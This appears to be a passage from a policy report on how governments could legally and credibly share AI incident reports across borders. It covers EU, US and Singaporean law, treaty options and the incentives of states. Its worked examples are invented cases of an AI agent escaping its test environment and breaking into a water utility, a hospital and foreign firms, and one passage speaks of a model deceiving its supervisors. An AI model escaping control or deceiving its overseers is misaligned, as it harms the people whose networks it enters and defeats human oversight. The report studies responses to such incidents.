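| Wed 2 p.m. | Thu 3 a.m. | Both sides report what they have found and close the alert |

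The developer's call at 11.30 a.m. is the least certain step, because no federal law requires it. If the company spent the day consulting its lawyers, Washington would have nothing to send through the channel, and Beijing would be left with evidence of an American intrusion into a city's water supply.

The two-hour argument in Washington is also realistic. One official wants to wait for the full log. A second worries that the message amounts to a confession. A third asks whether American intelligence has its own access to the same network, in which case a warning would lead Chinese investigators to it. The third objection is the hardest to answer, and the people who know may not be allowed to tell the duty officer. Requiring officials to decide within an hour would limit the delay, but it wouldn't remove the conflict between warning China and protecting American access.

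The message lists the addresses the agent used, the times, and the two new accounts, which the water company had not yet found. It leaves out the model's name, the method of escape and the agent's log. Beijing can check everything in the message within an hour or two, except the claim that nobody directed the agent. A real attacker could send a similar message as cover, but it would lose the access it wanted by revealing its accounts, so the warning is more believable than any assurance from a diplomat.

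The warning might also have been wrong. Suppose the developer's engineers found at 6 p.m. that the agent had never left the test, and that the logins came from a contractor servicing the pumps remotely from the United States. The United States would send a correction, and the waterworks would have lost one night of automatic operation. If China then issued a furious statement about false alarms, the next American duty officer would be slower to send a warning.

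A delay would do more damage. If the developer had found the traces only after seven weeks, as may have happened in the Medicare case, the Chinese authorities would have spent that time investigating what looked like an American attack. They might have publicly accused Washington or retaliated before anyone in Washington knew that the agent had escaped.

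## Laws that allow or block the transfer of incident data

An alert that lists only internet addresses and times raises few legal problems. But a full incident report can contain company secrets, people's names and possible evidence of a crime, so an official who sends one abroad may be breaking the law.

Suppose that in the invented case of the Californian agent, the developer's report to the EU's AI Office names the Australian electricity distributor and the Singaporean software firm as well as the French hospital. The AI Office now has information that Singapore needs, and its lawyers must decide how much of it the law allows the office to send.

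### Five obstacles for one report

The report identifies an unreleased model and explains how the test environment worked, which the developer will regard as trade secrets. The AI Act puts reports on frontier models under the confidentiality rules in Article 78, so the AI Office cannot simply forward these details. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act also binds officials to secrecy, but it lists cooperation with foreign response teams among the functions of the Commissioner of Cybersecurity, which gives officials a clear legal basis for warning those teams.

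The agent also read patients' appointment lists, and the report might include samples. EU institutions have their own data-protection regulation, which closely follows the GDPR and lets personal data go freely to countries whose protection the Commission has found adequate, such as the United Kingdom and South Korea. Singapore has no such finding, so the AI Office would need extra safeguards or a public-interest exception. Deleting the names would be better, since the software firm doesn't need them. Internet addresses are harder to classify, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that an address can be personal data if its holder has legal means to identify the user. The address of a developer's test machine in a data centre usually points to a company, so sharing it should raise few legal problems.

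A company's report starts out unclassified, but it becomes classified if an intelligence agency adds what it knows, for instance that it had already seen the agent in a network it was watching. One such sentence can stop a government from sharing a ten-page report abroad, so agencies should put intelligence in a separate annex.

If French prosecutors investigate the hospital break-in, the developer's log becomes evidence in an investigation that French law keeps secret. American prosecutors work under a similar rule when they use a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges. The secrecy mainly protects the investigators' own file, so a cyber agency that got the addresses directly from the company can generally still share them, and should do so before prosecutors ask it to wait.

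Export controls can apply even when the log is sent by email, because it may contain a working method of attack. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and sensitive technology, restrict some technology for making intrusion software. In 2017 they exempted technical information that people exchange when responding to a cyber incident. The EU and the United States have adopted the exemption, and Singapore, though not a member, largely follows the same control list. The exemption doesn't cover the attack software itself, so the AI Office should describe what the agent did and leave out the code.

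| Obstacle | Rule for the AI Office | Rule for a US federal agency | Rule in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | AI Act, Article 78 | Trade Secrets Act | Cybersecurity Act |
| Personal data | Regulation 2018/1725 | Privacy Act of 1974 | Public Sector (Governance) Act |
| Classified material | Commission Decision 2015/444 | Executive Order 13526 | Official Secrets Act |
| Criminal evidence | Criminal procedure law of the member state | Grand-jury secrecy; legal assistance treaties | Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters Act |
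| Export-controlled detail | Regulation 2021/821 on dual-use items | Export Administration Regulations | Strategic Goods (Control) Act |

Officials can get past most of these obstacles by redacting part of the report. Trade secrets are the exception, because the details foreign specialists most want are often the ones the company wants to protect.

### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act obliges the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the act to protect trade secrets, inspections, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The original text, available in the ETO AGORA database of AI laws, allows authorities to request only strictly necessary data and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. These limits suit alerts but would be awkward for a learning exchange, whose analysts compare incidents over several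 years. The analysts would have to write summaries that remain useful after the underlying data is deleted.

When a high-risk AI system causes a serious incident in the EU, the national authority that receives the report must notify the Commission immediately, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" among EU and national authorities as the purpose of the duty to keep information confidential. The recital does not mention governments outside the EU.

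Those governments appear in paragraph 5, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* reproduces. The Commission and member states may send them confidential information if all of these conditions hold:

- the exchange is necessary;
- it complies with the relevant international and trade agreements;
- the recipient is a regulatory authority;
- the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement, which may be bilateral or multilateral;
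- the arrangement guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

The third condition is a problem for the network of AI safety institutes because most of them are not regulators. Read literally, it would let the AI Office send a confidential report to an agency that licenses equipment but not to Britain's AI Security Institute, which could make far better use of it. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency probably qualifies, since it regulates critical infrastructure. In November 2024 the Commission signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety with Singapore that covers information exchange, but no public document shows that it contains the confidentiality guarantees that paragraph 5 requires. No arrangement for this purpose with any country is publicly known.

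Paragraph 4 is another possible basis for sharing, because it preserves the authorities' existing rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The AI Office could reasonably rely on it to send an urgent warning that contains no trade secrets. It is a weaker basis for sending confidential details, because it only preserves powers that come from other laws, and because paragraph 5 would have no purpose if paragraph 4 covered everything.

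A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 handles disclosure badly even within Europe, and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The Commission could offer similar terms to foreign authorities in one standard text, so it would not have to negotiate with each government separately.

### California's SB 53 and freedom of information

California's law has no equivalent of paragraph 5. The state's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services (OES) may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The list does not include foreign governments. The law doesn't expressly forbid sending them a report, but an official who did so would have no provision to rely on. The safe way for California to share a report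 with the Australian government is therefore through the US federal government, where federal secrecy rules apply.

Before sharing a report with anyone, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cyber-security and national security. OES's yearly report can include only anonymised and aggregated information. Because there are so few frontier developers and the threshold is so high, it might contain almost no information.

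SB 53 may let developers report to foreign authorities in an emergency. A developer that discovers an imminent danger to life must tell an "appropriate" authority, and the wording does not limit this to American authorities. If the danger were in Singapore, the Singaporean police would be an obvious choice. No court has considered this reading, and a developer would probably warn someone in California as well.

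Journalists cannot obtain the reports through California's public-records law. Legislators and the governor receive them, but companies may have asked for redactions to protect trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) reported. This secrecy makes the reports easier to share between governments, because a foreign partner need not worry that its information will become public. It also stops outsiders from checking whether OES acts on the reports.

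Governments that share incident reports would want to know how well the others can keep them secret. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts classified information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, material that another law protects, and many law-enforcement records. Executive Order 13526 also presumes that unauthorised disclosure of information from a foreign government harms national security, so a US agency can usually classify a foreign report and withhold it. The EU's rules on public access protect documents whose release would harm international relations, but commercial secrets can lose their protection if an overriding public interest requires disclosure. Singapore has no freedom-of-information law.

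The Australian government released emails and text messages about the Medicare breach within three months of OpenAI's warning. The release was useful to the public, but a foreign government might put less in its next message to Australia unless the two governments had agreed beforehand what Australia would keep confidential.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

American companies that share technical data with a competitor or a government agency could also face lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from such lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government.

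The act expired in September 2025 and lapsed twice before Congress extended it again, this time to 11 December 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure over speech on social media (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The House of Representatives put a renewal to 2035 into its annual defence bill, along with a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version when it left for the pre-election recess (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Banks, utilities and other industries are asking Congress to keep the provision (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing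 law through defense authorization*, 2026).

Business groups say a lapse would undermine Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearing house for finding and fixing software weaknesses, because its work depends on the act. There is little evidence that earlier lapses did much harm. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association through which companies share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. That would matter more for AI developers, which have only recently begun to share incidents.

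A more basic limit on pooling between governments is that the act's definition of the partners with whom a company may share excludes foreign governments. The act protects OpenAI if the company sends an agent's addresses to Google or the FBI, but not to Services Australia. It covers signs of cyber threats and defensive measures, which would include the agent's addresses but probably not an account of how a model deceived its supervisors. Daniel said the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, though he wants Congress to update them. The House's definition of AI might help, but it would not add foreign governments to the permitted partners.

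### Which instrument could carry an exchange

Governments have several ways to agree on an exchange, from a short memorandum to a treaty.

| Instrument | Who signs | How long it takes | What it can carry | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum between agencies | Heads of agencies, or ministers | Weeks to months | Anything each agency may already share under its own law | No legal remedy; the other side may stop sharing |
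| Agreement on classified information | Governments | Often years | Classified reports, under agreed storage and access rules | Investigation, protest, suspension of exchanges |
| Mutual legal assistance | Governments sign the treaty; justice authorities handle requests | Years for a treaty, then often months per request | Evidence for criminal cases | Diplomatic protest, refusal of later requests, possible challenge in court |
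| Council of Europe AI convention | States and the EU | Signed from 2024; not in force in September 2026 | General information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Discussion among the parties; no penalties |
| New treaty | States, usually followed by ratification | Usually several years | Whatever the parties agree, including a duty to notify | Whatever the treaty provides, often consultation or arbitration |

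A memorandum of understanding is the quickest option. The American and British AI safety institutes signed one in April 2024, five months after their governments promised cooperation at the first AI summit. But a memorandum cannot override a secrecy law, and it rarely lasts after goodwill between the governments fades. It works best when each country's law already permits the transfer, as Article 78 of the EU AI Act would if the Commission had suitable confidentiality arrangements.

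An agreement on classified information settles who may read a secret report, where the recipient stores it and who investigates a leak, but it doesn't oblige anyone to send anything. Japan and South Korea nearly signed one in 2012, but public anger in South Korea delayed it until 2016. In August 2019, during a trade dispute, South Korea announced that it would end the agreement, then reversed the decision hours before the agreement was due to end. Warnings about AI incidents would also be at risk if they depended on an agreement that politicians could use as leverage.

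Mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another for evidence, is too slow for incident alerts. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The process is useful later, if a prosecutor needs the developer's log in a form a court will accept.

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Legal scholars generally regard the convention as the first binding international treaty on AI. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By September 2026 the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Until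 the convention enters into force, signatories should avoid defeating its purpose, but this does not oblige them to share incident reports.

Even if it were in force, the convention would be a weak basis for pooling incident data. Its parties are to exchange relevant information only "as appropriate", the same qualification that weakens the G7's Hiroshima code, and they need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. The Medicare breach exposed only aggregate figures, so a party could plausibly decide that it affected human rights too little to mention. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis the article summarises, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Its future conference of parties might develop more specific expectations about incidents, and Portfolio suggests that some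 governments may be slow to ratify partly because they are wary of this.

A new treaty could create the duty that the other instruments lack, but treaties usually take years. The UN General Assembly decided to start work on a cybercrime convention in December 2019 and adopted the text in December 2024, after which states still had to ratify it. The 1986 treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents took only months, because the Chernobyl disaster had just given governments a strong reason to hurry.

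### Originator control with more than two members

Originator control requires a state to get the source's consent before passing information on. This adds almost no burden when only two governments share reports. If France sends Australia a report, there are no other members that would need to ask for it.

The delay from asking for consent grows quickly in a larger pool, because the most useful documents combine several countries' reports. If analysts compare five intrusions by the same agent, each reported by a different government, they need five consents to send their summary to Kenya. Suppose every government eventually consents, and each answers within a day 90% of the time, independently of the others. All five will answer within a day only 59% of the time. With ten governments, the figure falls to 35%.

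Analysts also can't always tell whose information is in a sentence. A conclusion such as "the agent reuses stolen passwords" may rest on one secret report and four public ones. A cautious analyst will ask permission, even if it may not be needed, or leave the sentence out, so documents that combine sources lose useful details.

Separate confidentiality arrangements add to the work. The October meeting at which Singapore proposed its pilot had 23 participants, and they would need 253 arrangements if every pair negotiated its own. A single text that all 23 accepted would take much less work overall, even if it took longer to write than any one of those arrangements.

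Governments can keep originator control without requiring recipients to ask permission each time they share a report. A contributor can clear a report for all members when filing it, and should say whether this includes countries that join later. It can also split the report into a releasable summary and a restricted remainder, as intelligence agencies already do. For urgent alerts, members could agree that a contributor consents if it doesn't object within two hours. Some intelligence services would reject that rule, and they could keep their most sensitive reports out of the pool.

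### Limits on the use of shared reports

A government that receives an incident report could use it for purposes other than safety. A prosecutor could charge the developer, a regulator could fine it, and a trade official could cite the report when refusing an export licence. A Chinese developer whose agent ran on rented American chips would have reason to worry about an export licence refusal.

Some national laws already restrict how authorities may use the data that companies share with them. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 bars authorities from using the threat data they receive to regulate a company's lawful activities, but lets them use it to prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud. Australia passed a similar "limited use" rule in 2024 for information that companies give the Australian Signals Directorate about cyber incidents.

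Article 26 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is a good model for exchanges between states. It lets police in one country send information to another without waiting for a request. Before sending it, they can ask the recipient to keep it confidential or use it only under certain conditions. If the recipient cannot accept the conditions, it must say so, and the sender decides whether to send the information anyway. A recipient that accepts the information on those conditions is bound by them.

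The procedure suits AI incidents because the sender learns about problems before sending any information. But the article was written for criminal investigations, so a pool would need its own conditions. They could read: "The recipient will use this report only to find, stop or prevent AI incidents. It will not use the report as evidence, as grounds for a penalty, or in decisions on trade and export licences, without the sender's written consent."

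Victims could fairly object that this protects careless companies. The clause should therefore restrict the use of the report but leave the facts open to investigation. If Singaporean police found the agent's traces on the software firm's own computers, they could still use them. It is harder to decide whether they could use traces they found only because of the report. A strict pool would exclude that evidence too, but few governments would agree to ignore a serious crime, so an exception for deaths or serious injuries seems sensible.

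An agency that signs a memorandum promising to keep incident reports confidential cannot bind its country's courts or parliament, so a judge could still order it to hand over a report. Governments that want a firm guarantee would have to change their own laws, as Australia did.

### A lawful message from Paris to Singapore

In the invented case, the shortest lawful route runs from CERT-FR, the response team of the French cyber-security agency ANSSI, to SingCERT, the response team within Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. This route avoids the AI Office's confidentiality rules. CERT-FR already has the hospital's report, and the EU's NIS2 directive lets national response teams exchange relevant information with their counterparts outside the EU. Neither side needs a new treaty or memorandum.

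CERT-FR doesn't know about the Singaporean victim, though. The AI Office can ask the developer to send CERT-FR the list of victims and addresses, since NIS2 lets companies share this information voluntarily. The developer's consent removes the trade-secret problem for that list, and a developer that wants to limit the damage has good reason to agree. If it refuses, the AI Office can still send a bare warning under Article 78(4).

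Before CERT-FR sends its message, it should remove the following:

| Detail | Reason for removing it |
|---|---|
| Patients' names and appointments, and hospital staff accounts | Data protection, and Singapore does not need them |
| The hospital's name and its weakness | The hospital may not have closed the hole |
| The Australian victim's name | Australia should receive its own message |
| The model's name, the agent's instructions and its full log | Trade secrets, and the log may reveal what the model can do |
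| Working attack code | Export controls |
| Material from a police file or an intelligence agency | Criminal procedure and secrecy laws |
| Anything another government supplied | Originator control |

The remaining details are the software firm's name, the addresses the agent used, its login times, the accounts it used at the firm, whether the developer has stopped it, and a Paris telephone number. CERT-FR can mark the message AMBER, which lets SingCERT pass it to the firm but not publish it. The firm could then search its records the same day. Singapore's AI Safety Institute would still know almost nothing about why the agent left its test environment, because the log that might explain it would stay in Europe.

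## Why a state reports or stays silent

A government can have a lawful way to send an incident report abroad, as France does in the invented case, and still keep the report to itself. Its own country bears the drawbacks of sending the report, while other countries get most of the benefit.

### Costs and gains

| Cost | What can happen after a report | Who mostly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma | The reporting country looks careless next to countries that stay silent | Any country that reports |
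| Exposed weakness | Attackers learn how the agent got in, and try the same route | The victim's country |
| Revealed capability | Rivals learn what an unreleased model can do | The developer's country |
| Liability | Foreign courts and regulators use the report against the developer | The developer's country |
| Market loss | Foreign customers drop the model, or foreign governments restrict it | The developer's country |

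A state that reports an incident may get warnings from others, technical help, and the chance to explain an intrusion as an accident before the victim calls it an attack. Reporting also helps a country with frontier developers protect its own people, since agents that escape from American tests can harm American companies, as they did at Hugging Face. But the drawbacks of reporting are immediate, while most of the benefits come later and depend on what other governments do.

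A state sometimes stays silent because it does not know an incident has happened. Australia could not have reported the Medicare breach in July, because no Australian official knew about it then. Outsiders cannot tell whether a state is unaware of an incident or concealing it, which makes it hard to punish concealment fairly.

### A pool of twenty members

Some invented numbers show how these incentives work. Nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

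Suppose a pool has 20 members, and each has one incident a year to report. The sender of a report loses 5 units of value, and every other member gains 1. If everyone reports, each member gains 19 units from the others' reports and loses 5 by sending its own, for a net gain of 14.

If every member can read every report, a member that withholds its own still receives the other 19 and saves 5, so it gets 19 instead of 14. Withholding saves 5 whatever the others do, so if all 20 members reason this way, nobody reports and everyone gets nothing. Goodwill alone is a weak defence against this free-riding.

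If only members that contribute can read the reports, and all the others report, a member gets 14 by reporting and 0 by withholding. In general, when all the others in a pool of n members report, a member does better by reporting if (n−1)b is greater than c, where b is what a member gains from each report by another member and c is what it loses by sending its own. In this example, a member gains by reporting only if at least six others report, because five reports just offset its loss. The pool can therefore settle with everyone reporting or with nobody reporting.

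*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes both situations. The open pool is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, at least if they meet only once. The contributors-only pool is closer to Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which hunters can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will stay leaves to chase a rabbit, and the others get nothing. Restricting access to contributors therefore removes the reward for cheating, but members still need confidence that enough of the others will report.

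Excluding non-contributors is also hard. Few governments would withhold an urgent alert from a foreign hospital because its health ministry had filed no reports, so the threat of exclusion is believable only for reports shared for learning. A member could keep its access by filing trivial reports, unless someone judges their quality.

### When only two members have developers

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so suppose that only two of the 20 members have incidents to report. If both report, each gains 1 from the other's report and loses 5 by submitting its own. That is a net loss of 4, so neither reports. Restricting access does not help, because the other 18 members have nothing to contribute. Yet each report would be worth a total of 19 to the other members, more than the 5 its sender would lose.

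Countries that only use the models could make sharing worthwhile for countries with developers by reporting what goes wrong when they use them. If all 18 did so, a country with a developer would benefit overall as long as each user country's report was worth at least 0.22 times as much to it as a report from the other developer's country. If only nine had something to report, the minimum would rise to 0.44.

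The usefulness of user reports depends on the incident. They could be very useful for failures in ordinary use, such as a hospital system that gives wrong doses, and for models that anyone can download, because their developers may never see the logs. They are probably much less useful for escapes from a developer's own tests, because the developer has the best record of them and the victim may never notice the intruder.

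User countries also gain more than countries with developers. If a user country's report is worth 0.25 to everyone and every report still costs 5, a user country gains 1.25 a year and a country with a developer gains 0.5. User countries probably also face lower costs because they have no unreleased models to protect, which would widen the gap. This is consistent with the United States and China not joining the September call for shared reporting.

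### Two states that can stop sharing

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that withholds a report now may not receive reports later. Suppose two states each send the other one report a year. Sending a report lowers the sender's payoff by 4 and raises the recipient's by 10, so each state gains 6 a year. If one discovers that the other has withheld a report, it stops sharing for good.

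Each state values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, either because it is impatient or because the arrangement may not survive. The future exchange is worth 54 today. A state that withholds one report saves 4 but loses the 54 if the other side finds out. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected loss is 5.4, so the state does better to report. If the chance is one in fifty, the expected loss is about 1.1, which is less than the 4 it saves by withholding.

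More generally, let δ be the weight a state gives to next year (0.9 here) and q the chance of detection. Sharing lasts if c/b, the cost of a report divided by its value to the recipient, is at most δq/(1−δ+δq). The table gives this limit as a percentage.

| Chance that the other side detects a withheld report | Limit if next year counts for 90% | Limit if next year counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 90% | 50% |
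| One in ten | 47% | 9% |
| One in fifty | 15% | 2% |

The right-hand column could apply to two rivals who doubt that their agreement will survive their next dispute. They would share a report only if doing so had almost no downside for them, or if withholding it was very likely to be discovered.

The chance of detecting an AI incident varies widely. Outsiders exposed the attack on RubyGems and the attempts on the website of Canada's national library. A failed escape that never left the developer's network is almost undetectable from abroad, so a state risks little by keeping it quiet. User countries can help in a second way by reporting unexplained agents, since each report makes it more likely that someone will notice when the developer's government has stayed silent.

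Permanently ending the exchange is also a harsh response to evidence that is often ambiguous. A government that did so after every suspicious silence would soon have no partners, and would have lost some that were silent only because they did not know about the incident. A one-year suspension is more forgiving but deters less. In this example, it would deter withholding if detection were certain, but not if the chance of detection were one in ten.

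### The security dilemma

So far, what a state loses by reporting has been a fixed number. Between rivals, it also depends on what the recipient might do with the report. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe, a problem Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could raid any other country's coast or cut off its colonies. A cyber agency that collects reports on AI break-ins purely for defence could cause similar alarm, as China's two-day rule for software flaws did.

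Jervis argues that fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that would lose little if cheated can wait to see what the other side does. Governments therefore have good reason to start an exchange with reports that would do them little harm if the other side gave nothing back, such as those on closed incidents.

Guarantees can have a similar effect. Jervis discusses a proposal in 1970s Rhodesia to promise white residents a fair price for their property if they left. Each feared being among the last to sell, so the promise would have made it easier for them to stay. A fund that compensated developers for losses after a candid report might work the same way, though taxpayers could reasonably ask why they should insure some of the world's richest companies.

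### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom agree to limit weapons even when doing so would save both sides money. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants assurance that it has not. An agreement needs enough monitoring to make cheating too risky, but inspectors who visit a base also learn how to attack it. No agreement is possible if the monitoring one side needs would give it too great an advantage over the other.

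The paper tests this argument on three periods. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after 1991 because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, but the inspections never convinced the world of that. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

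The evidence is fairly persuasive because the same obstacle appears in very different settings, but it does not show how often the obstacle was decisive. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though states also had other reasons to arm.

Secrets are especially hard to protect when they sit next to the thing that needs checking. The full log of an agent's escape, for example, also reveals what the model can do. But if an agent leaves traces in a foreign network, the victim's government can examine them without entering the developer's offices, much as a state can observe a rival's warships from outside. Rivals should therefore find it easier to agree to report actual intrusions into each other's networks than near misses inside a laboratory.

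A shared pool of incident reports also requires less transparency than an arms agreement. Engineers can learn from 50 honest reports even if another 50 are missing, whereas one hidden weapons programme can defeat the purpose of a ban. Transparency conflicts most with security when governments try to count and verify incidents and want proof that the list is complete.

### Bodies that keep secrets

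A state that does not trust every member of a pool may still trust a neutral office. *Secrets in Global Governance*, a draft book chapter by Carnegie and Carson, is about states that know something useful but would suffer if everyone knew it. In 1962, the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba and won considerable support. According to an internal CIA memo the following year, the disclosures had taught the Soviets which mistakes to avoid.

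Carnegie and Carson argue that removing sensitive details before sharing often fails. The details are usually what makes a claim useful, and a government that publishes only its conclusions looks as if it has something to hide. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give the European Union its firms' input costs, saying competitors would benefit. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its companies or concealing a violation. A government that sends only a bland summary of a frontier developer's incident will meet the same suspicion.

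Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international body that receives the full details, limits them to a few staff, checks the claim and publishes only its conclusions. The body needs secure systems and a reputation for being unbiased. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, likewise considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms agreements, despite the risks to the agencies that provide the intelligence and the organisations that receive it.

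The best evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that states shared more intelligence with the agency after it strengthened its protection of such material. Interviews for the book also suggested that leaks from the organisations studied were rare, although interviewees had some reason to describe their own security favourably. One admitted that member states expect a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems.

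That admission matters more for AI than for most subjects. A vault that keeps out all but the most capable spies is good enough for many trade secrets, but those spies work for the governments from which a frontier developer most wants to hide its logs. The IAEA evidence also mostly concerns states that inform on others. A government gains from exposing a rival's secret reactor, but it gains much less from reporting its own developer's escaped agent. A vault would make such a report less risky, but the government would still need a reason to file it.

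### Bad news and travel bans

From 1951, international regulations required governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of cholera, plague and yellow fever outbreaks within 24 hours. The WHO could not enforce this, and governments often stayed silent because they feared losing trade and travel, according to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000).

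In February 2003 China told the WHO about 300 cases of SARS, a new respiratory disease, 87 days after the date China later gave for the start of the outbreak. A sick doctor carried the virus to Hong Kong that month, and it eventually infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries (*Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*). International health rules did not clearly oblige China to report SARS, because it was not on their list of notifiable diseases. AI laws that list specific kinds of incident could likewise leave new kinds unreported.

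Governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2005. States must now report any event that may be an international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and the WHO can act on news from other sources and ask the state to confirm it within a day. Delays still occur. According to the WHO, it asked China on 1 January 2020 about pneumonia cases in Wuhan and received an answer on 3 January.

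*Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) examined how quickly states reported disease outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found that both inability and unwillingness delayed reports. Better laboratories would therefore not prevent every delay. If unwillingness also delays AI incident reports, training officials and buying monitoring software will help only the governments that already want to report.

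South Africa's experience in 2021 shows why a government might be unwilling to report. On 24 November it reported a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron, that its scientists had quickly identified. Some 56 countries had imposed travel measures by 28 November (NZ Herald). By 13 December, 90 countries had banned travel to South Africa, and ticket sales for trips to, from and within the country had fallen from about 45% of their pre-pandemic level to about 7% (IATA, *Swift air travel recovery in South Africa as restrictions ease*). Tourism businesses lost at least a billion rand ($61.9 million) in bookings within days (Harrisberg, 2021).

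The WHO's director-general said Botswana and South Africa were "being penalized by others for doing the right thing" (UN News' *COVID-19*). The WHO also warned, in advice that IATA (2021) quoted, that blanket travel bans discourage countries from sharing data. IATA represents airlines, so it had its own reasons to oppose the bans. Britain, the first country to impose one, lifted it on 15 December, when Omicron was already the dominant strain there, according to the journal article *Omicron*.

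The episode shows that honest reporting can harm the country that does it, but not that the bans made other countries hide later variants. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, the regulations were revised to limit unwarranted restrictions as well as to increase reporting. The episode also shows that this limit is weak, since states that go beyond the WHO's advice must explain their health reasons but face no penalty if the reasons are poor.

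The AI equivalent of a travel ban would be other governments rushing to block a company's models after its government reported an incident. Members of a reporting pool could promise not to do this for 30 days if the developer had stopped the agent and informed the victims. Governments would rightly refuse to promise this while the danger continued, and some would break the promise under pressure from voters. A narrow promise with a fixed end date is at least easier to honor than a general appeal for restraint.

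### Vaccines in return for reports

The evidence for rewarding reports is stronger. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines meningitis reports from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55, too much for many travellers from affected countries. Governments that reported cases risked drawing attention to their own pilgrims. In 1996 a new international programme began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show a district had passed the epidemic threshold, so reporting now brought help.

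Under the Saudi rule, an additional 5.0% of countries a year stopped reporting any meningitis cases, compared with the earlier trend. Once countries had to report cases to get vaccine, 6.2% more countries began reporting each year. Measles reporting, which neither policy affected, did not change in the same way. When Laxminarayan and his co-authors used measles as a comparison, the fall in meningitis reporting became smaller and less certain, while the rise after 1996 remained strong.

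The drop in reports was largest in countries outside the "meningitis belt", where outbreaks had been rare. Nobody would have believed a government in the belt that reported no cases. This offers some hope for AI. A government whose companies run thousands of agents could hardly claim a year without a near miss, though a government with only one little-known developer could.

The WHO also standardised its reporting methods when the vaccine programme started, which probably explains part of the rise, and Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that data of this kind cannot prove causes. The study still supports rewarding countries for reports over merely asking for them. A pool for AI could offer a reporting government a team of analysts to search its networks, early access to other members' protective measures, or free testing of the model that failed. Such offers would be worth less to a country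 with a large AI industry than vaccines were to a poor country in an epidemic.

Penalizing silence can also encourage governments to report. Malani and Laxminarayan, in *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks*, model a government that has imperfect private evidence of an outbreak. They find that some sanctions don't discourage reporting. If other countries restrict trade because they suspect a hidden outbreak, the government has less to lose by reporting it. Insurers or public buyers could apply this to AI by demanding stricter safeguards for models from countries that report nothing. But Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations often weakens a rule, partly because it reveals how many others are breaking it. If a yearly list named 15 of 20 countries as late reporters, the other five might conclude that they need not report on time.

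### Biological-weapons returns

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports instead, and they later added more forms. The reports cover high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes.

Around 70 of some 165 members filed a return each year in the early 2010s, compared with around 100 of some 185 in the early 2020s. An online filing system and more help for officials may have contributed to the increase. Members face no penalty for missing a year, and many have few laboratories to declare and few staff to fill in the forms, so a missing return is weak evidence of bad intentions.

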